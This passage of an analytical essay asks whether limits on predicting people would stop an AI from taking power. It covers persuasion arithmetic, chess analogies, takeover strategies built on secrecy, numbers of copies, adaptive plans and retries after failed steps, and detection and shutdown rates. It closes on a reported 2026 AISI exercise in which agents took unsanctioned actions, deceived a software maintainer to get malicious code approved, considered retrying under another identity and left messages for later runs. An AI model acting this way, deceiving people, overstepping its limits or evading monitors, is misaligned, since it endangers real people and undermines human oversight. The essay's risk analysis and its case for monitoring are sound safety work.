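The AI decided the vote, but it failed to persuade 94 of every 100 people it talked to, and more than 99% of voters did what they would have done anyway. It doesn't need to know in advance which 6,060 people will switch, because if people decide independently, the number who switch will typically vary by only about 75.

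This works only because the vote is close. If the tram had 60% support, the AI would need to change the minds of one in six of its supporters. It would also have to talk to them shortly before the vote, because the effects faded quickly, and an AI on the other side could cancel its gains. The figure of six in a hundred is also an assumption, and votes may be harder to change than opinions on less familiar issues. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters only about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

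Directing particular people is much harder. Suppose the AI has a 48% chance of persuading any given person, independently of the others. If its plan requires ten named officials to say yes, the chance that all ten do is 0.48^10, or about one in 1,500. But if it needs only one of them, the chance of getting at least one yes is 1 − 0.52^10, or 99.9%.

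## Would an AI have to predict everyone to be dangerous?

An AI that tried to take power from humanity would meet far more resistance than one that tried to stop a tram line. Some sceptics think the limits on prediction would defeat it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To take power from humanity, an AI would have to foresee how people will respond to what it does.
2. No intelligence, however great, can foresee those responses far ahead.
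3. So an AI far more intelligent than people would have only a modest advantage over them.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* comes closest to defending the whole argument. Guinn treats intelligence as the ability to predict the future and choose actions accordingly, so the first premise follows almost by definition. He supports the second by citing chaos and the exponential growth of possible futures. He adds that people could build machines with no goals of their own and use them against a hostile AI. Sotala attributes a similar argument to Monica Anderson (2010) and Neil Lawrence (2016).

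Heninger and Johnson point out that a superintelligence could have little room to outdo people at a task, either because people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because nobody can do it well. They think some human behaviour is too hard for anyone to predict, but they conclude only that this might make people harder to manipulate. They expect a superintelligence to have plenty of room to exceed human ability at other tasks.

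Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) without relying on chaos. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they think trained people already persuade others and forecast political events about as well as anything could, because the remaining errors come from randomness in the events themselves. They also separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that people can keep a very capable AI from gaining much power.

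The first premise is too strong. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. The plotters had ordinary human foresight and can't have known what every soldier and minister would do. They usually started with troops, which an AI might not have. But the successful coups show that people can seize a country while knowing only a few things about how others will respond, such as whether the garrison near the palace will fight.

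### Predicting the winner but not the moves

An ordinary player can predict that Stockfish will win, but not which moves it will make. This earlier example comes from If Anyone Builds It, the site that accompanies the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares think that as AIs acting in the real world get smarter, it likewise becomes harder to predict what they will do and easier to predict that they will get what they were aiming for.

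A club player can expect Stockfish to beat her without knowing which moves it will make, even though the moves determine the result. Suppose she estimates the probability of each move Stockfish could make in every position, then simulates games by drawing moves from those estimates. The simulated Stockfish would play at roughly her own level and win about half its games against her. But she expects the real Stockfish to win almost every time, because she knows its record.

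Stockfish, like any program that uses minimax search, wins without knowing which reply its opponent will choose, so the sceptics' first premise is false in chess.

The chess analogy is weaker as evidence about the real world. Chess has fixed rules and a complete list of legal moves, while people can respond to an AI in ways it has never considered. Chess players also start with equal forces, whereas an AI may start without money, machines or legal rights. In Go, the program KataGo lost its match against Shin Jin-seo when he had a head start of only two stones. People may also switch off an AI that tries to take power and fails, whereas a chess program can play again after losing.

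People are also confident in Stockfish because of its record over thousands of games, and no AI has a record of taking over countries. The analogy therefore suggests that if an AI were as much better than people at getting what it wants in the world as Stockfish is at chess, people should expect to lose, even if they couldn't say how. It doesn't show that any AI will be that much better.

Some of the differences favour the AI, though. Chess players know they are playing, and they take turns. An AI could act before anyone realised there was a contest, and do a great deal while people were still discussing their first response. If people lost, they might not get another chance.

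### Winning through secrecy or numbers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for the technological and other advantages an AI would need to dominate the world. In his account, the AI prepares in secret until it is strong enough to act openly. It has to judge whether people will notice its preparations and whether they could resist once it does act openly, which is a much smaller task than predicting what each of them will do.

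The difficult assumption is that an AI could gain such an advantage before anyone stopped it. Sotala reviewed research on human expertise to see how far AI might surpass it, and concluded only that a rapid rise to significant real-world capabilities can't be ruled out.

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs might not need to be smarter than people. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Even if each copy were no better than Ben at predicting people, together they would outnumber every army in the world. Developers could instead run fewer copies faster. A copy that thought 100 times as fast as a person would do more than three months of thinking each day.

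The sceptics' second premise doesn't rebut Karnofsky's argument, because that argument doesn't rely on better foresight. But his argument has other weaknesses. The copies would need computers and electricity that people control, at least at first. They would also have to work together, and they might share blind spots, as copies of KataGo do.

### Plans that work whatever people do

Whether the sceptics are right depends mostly on whether an AI could find a plan that succeeds across most of the ways people might respond.

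As before, let *R*(*a*, *c*) be the result when the AI does *a* and people do *c*. If *P*(*c*) is the probability that people do *c*, the plan's chance of success is

*S*(*a*) = the sum of *P*(*c*) over every *c* for which *R*(*a*, *c*) is what the AI wants.

If some plan has an *S* close to 1, as the barriers on the road did, the AI gains little by predicting *c*. But if every plan works against only a narrow range of responses, the AI has to predict the response before it can choose the right plan, and the sceptics' first premise is true.

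An AI can rely much less on prediction if its plan allows it to react to what people do. Suppose a plan has ten steps, people can respond to each step in two equally likely ways, and the AI has a different reply that defeats each response. If the AI must choose all ten replies in advance, it has one chance in 1,024 of getting them all right. If it can wait to see each response, it succeeds every time without predicting any of them. Prediction therefore matters most when the AI has to commit early, for example because an action takes months to have any effect, or when people can hide their response until it is too late to counter.

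Nobody has shown whether there is a plan like this for taking power from humanity. Ismail's theorem doesn't rule one out, because it assumes that people can read the machine's strategy. Whether one exists depends on what the AI controls, who can switch it off, and how quickly they would find out that they should.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between an AI's capability and its power. They recommend borrowing methods from computer security, such as giving a system access only to what it needs for its task, monitoring what it does and making its actions reversible. These measures can block some of an AI's plans that would otherwise have worked, without making people any harder to predict.

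### What a second try is worth

Long plans often fail even when each step is likely to work. If a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

Suppose an AI's plan has ten steps, each attempt at a step has a 10% chance of failing, and the AI can retry each step once. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The chance that the whole plan succeeds rises from about 35% without retries to 0.99^10, or about 90%, even though the AI is no better at predicting anyone.

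But a failed attempt may alert people. Let *d* be the chance that they notice it and shut the AI down before it can try again. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *d*) × 0.9, which gives these results for the ten-step plan:

| Chance that a failed attempt leads to shutdown | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 100% | 35% |

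If people catch every failure, the option to retry is worthless. Catching only half of them still removes more than half of the benefit.

Successful steps can also expose the AI. Suppose people never notice failures, but each of the first nine successes has a 10% chance of leading to a shutdown. Even with retries, the plan's chance of success then falls from 90% to 35%.

These figures assume that the steps are independent. If a step fails because it is impossible, trying again won't help. But if every step depends on the same thing, such as whether anyone is reading the system's logs, the steps will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the plan would succeed 90% of the time with no retries. The figures also assume that shutting the AI down works, which is less certain if it has copied itself to computers that nobody is watching.

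### Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction based on their view of human limits. They wrote that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They set no deadline and acknowledged that it was unclear how much to allow for human weaknesses such as poor calibration and limited patience.

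The forecasting half has held up so far, but only just. By September 2026, AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. In July, seventeen AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard from the Forecasting Research Institute, but that leaderboard covers only ForecastBench's questions from public data series, where looking up a lot of data helps. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch complains that the excitement far exceeds the measured results and calls for a proper competition. No contest has yet tested AI against a team of trained people on geopolitical questions alone.

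*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. The forecasting prediction has not yet been falsified, but it could be soon, since AI has improved faster than many forecasters expected. In July, Astral Codex Ten reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, which was still running. The AI victory that Hindustan Times reported came on 5 September.

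Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls the prediction a great test case. If AI forecasting levels off near the best human forecasters, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion and research too, at least for a while. If it keeps improving, he would expect AI to far surpass people in other skills too. He expects a decisive answer within two years. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* replies that he gives Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit even if they are right about forecasting. That seems correct, because a limit on how well anyone can predict elections wouldn't imply a limit on how well an AI can write software or run a company.

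It is also hard to tell how much forecasting can still improve. In 2010 Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues reported that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% for sports and 6% for films. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that these percentages measure a reduction in root mean squared error (the square root of the Brier score, for yes-or-no events), not how often the forecasts were right. The small differences therefore may not mean that both methods were near the limit.

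A small reduction in this measure can correspond to a large difference in skill. Suppose one forecaster gives both teams a 50% chance in every match, and another correctly identifies a favourite with a 62% chance. The second forecaster's error is √(0.62 × 0.38), or 0.485, which is only 3% lower than the first's error of 0.5. But the second forecaster picks the winner 62% of the time, and someone betting on those picks at even odds would make an average profit of 24% per bet.

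Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion concerns getting people to act "against their own self-interest." Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did, but the participants were giving away part of a £1 bonus. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test, in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. The newer result counts against the broader idea that trained people are already about as persuasive as anything could be, but it doesn't falsify Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

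Phishing is closer to what they had in mind, because clicking a link in a fraudulent email is against the recipient's interests. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent test emails to 101 volunteers. AI-written emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same share as emails written by human experts. That fits the prediction, though the models are now old and clicking a link is a small request.

The self-interest condition also leaves out much of the persuasion that could make an AI dangerous. Someone who approves a payment or opens a door for an AI may think they are just doing their job.

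Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to have published a reply to these results. *At a glance* lists their main essays up to August 2026, and none of the titles since the prediction mentions forecasting or persuasion. In a 2026 interview in Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan emphasises the many bottlenecks between what AI can do and its effects on the world, and he expects those effects to unfold over decades.

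Those bottlenecks may not slow down an attack. In an essay on government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They want governments to invest in resilience, which means spreading defences across society instead of relying on a single barrier. Such defences could help a lot even if each is imperfect. If they cut the success rate of each attempt in the ten-step plan from 90% to 70%, the chance that the plan succeeds with one retry per step falls from 90% to 39%.

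### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran AI agents through a cybersecurity exercise 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used deception to press its maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

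AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of the models' safety filters. The agent was trying to complete its exercise, not to take power, and AISI isn't sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led agents to believe they couldn't finish the exercise within the rules.

The refusal shows that a careful person can stop one of the most capable models of 2026, even when it lies to them. But one refusal is little evidence of how often people would refuse. If such requests succeeded 90% of the time, one in ten would still fail. Laplace's rule for estimating a chance from a few trials starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. After a single failure, it gives the next attempt a one in three chance of success.

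Even a low success rate may be enough for an AI that can ask many people. If only 2% of maintainers would approve its request, an AI that approached 100 of them independently would have an 87% chance of getting at least one approval. To prevent this, the maintainers would have to warn one another, or somebody would have to stop the AI, before it had asked them all.

Unusual network traffic, rather than the refusal, led AISI to stop the agent. Its security team noticed the traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. By then, someone had publicly challenged the agent's code, and the agent had considered trying again as somebody else. One agent had also left messages that later agents found and used, so an unsuccessful run could still help the next one.

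AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was "narrow" because it depended on people being vigilant. It is now adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. That could stop a second attempt even if no one predicted what the agent would try.
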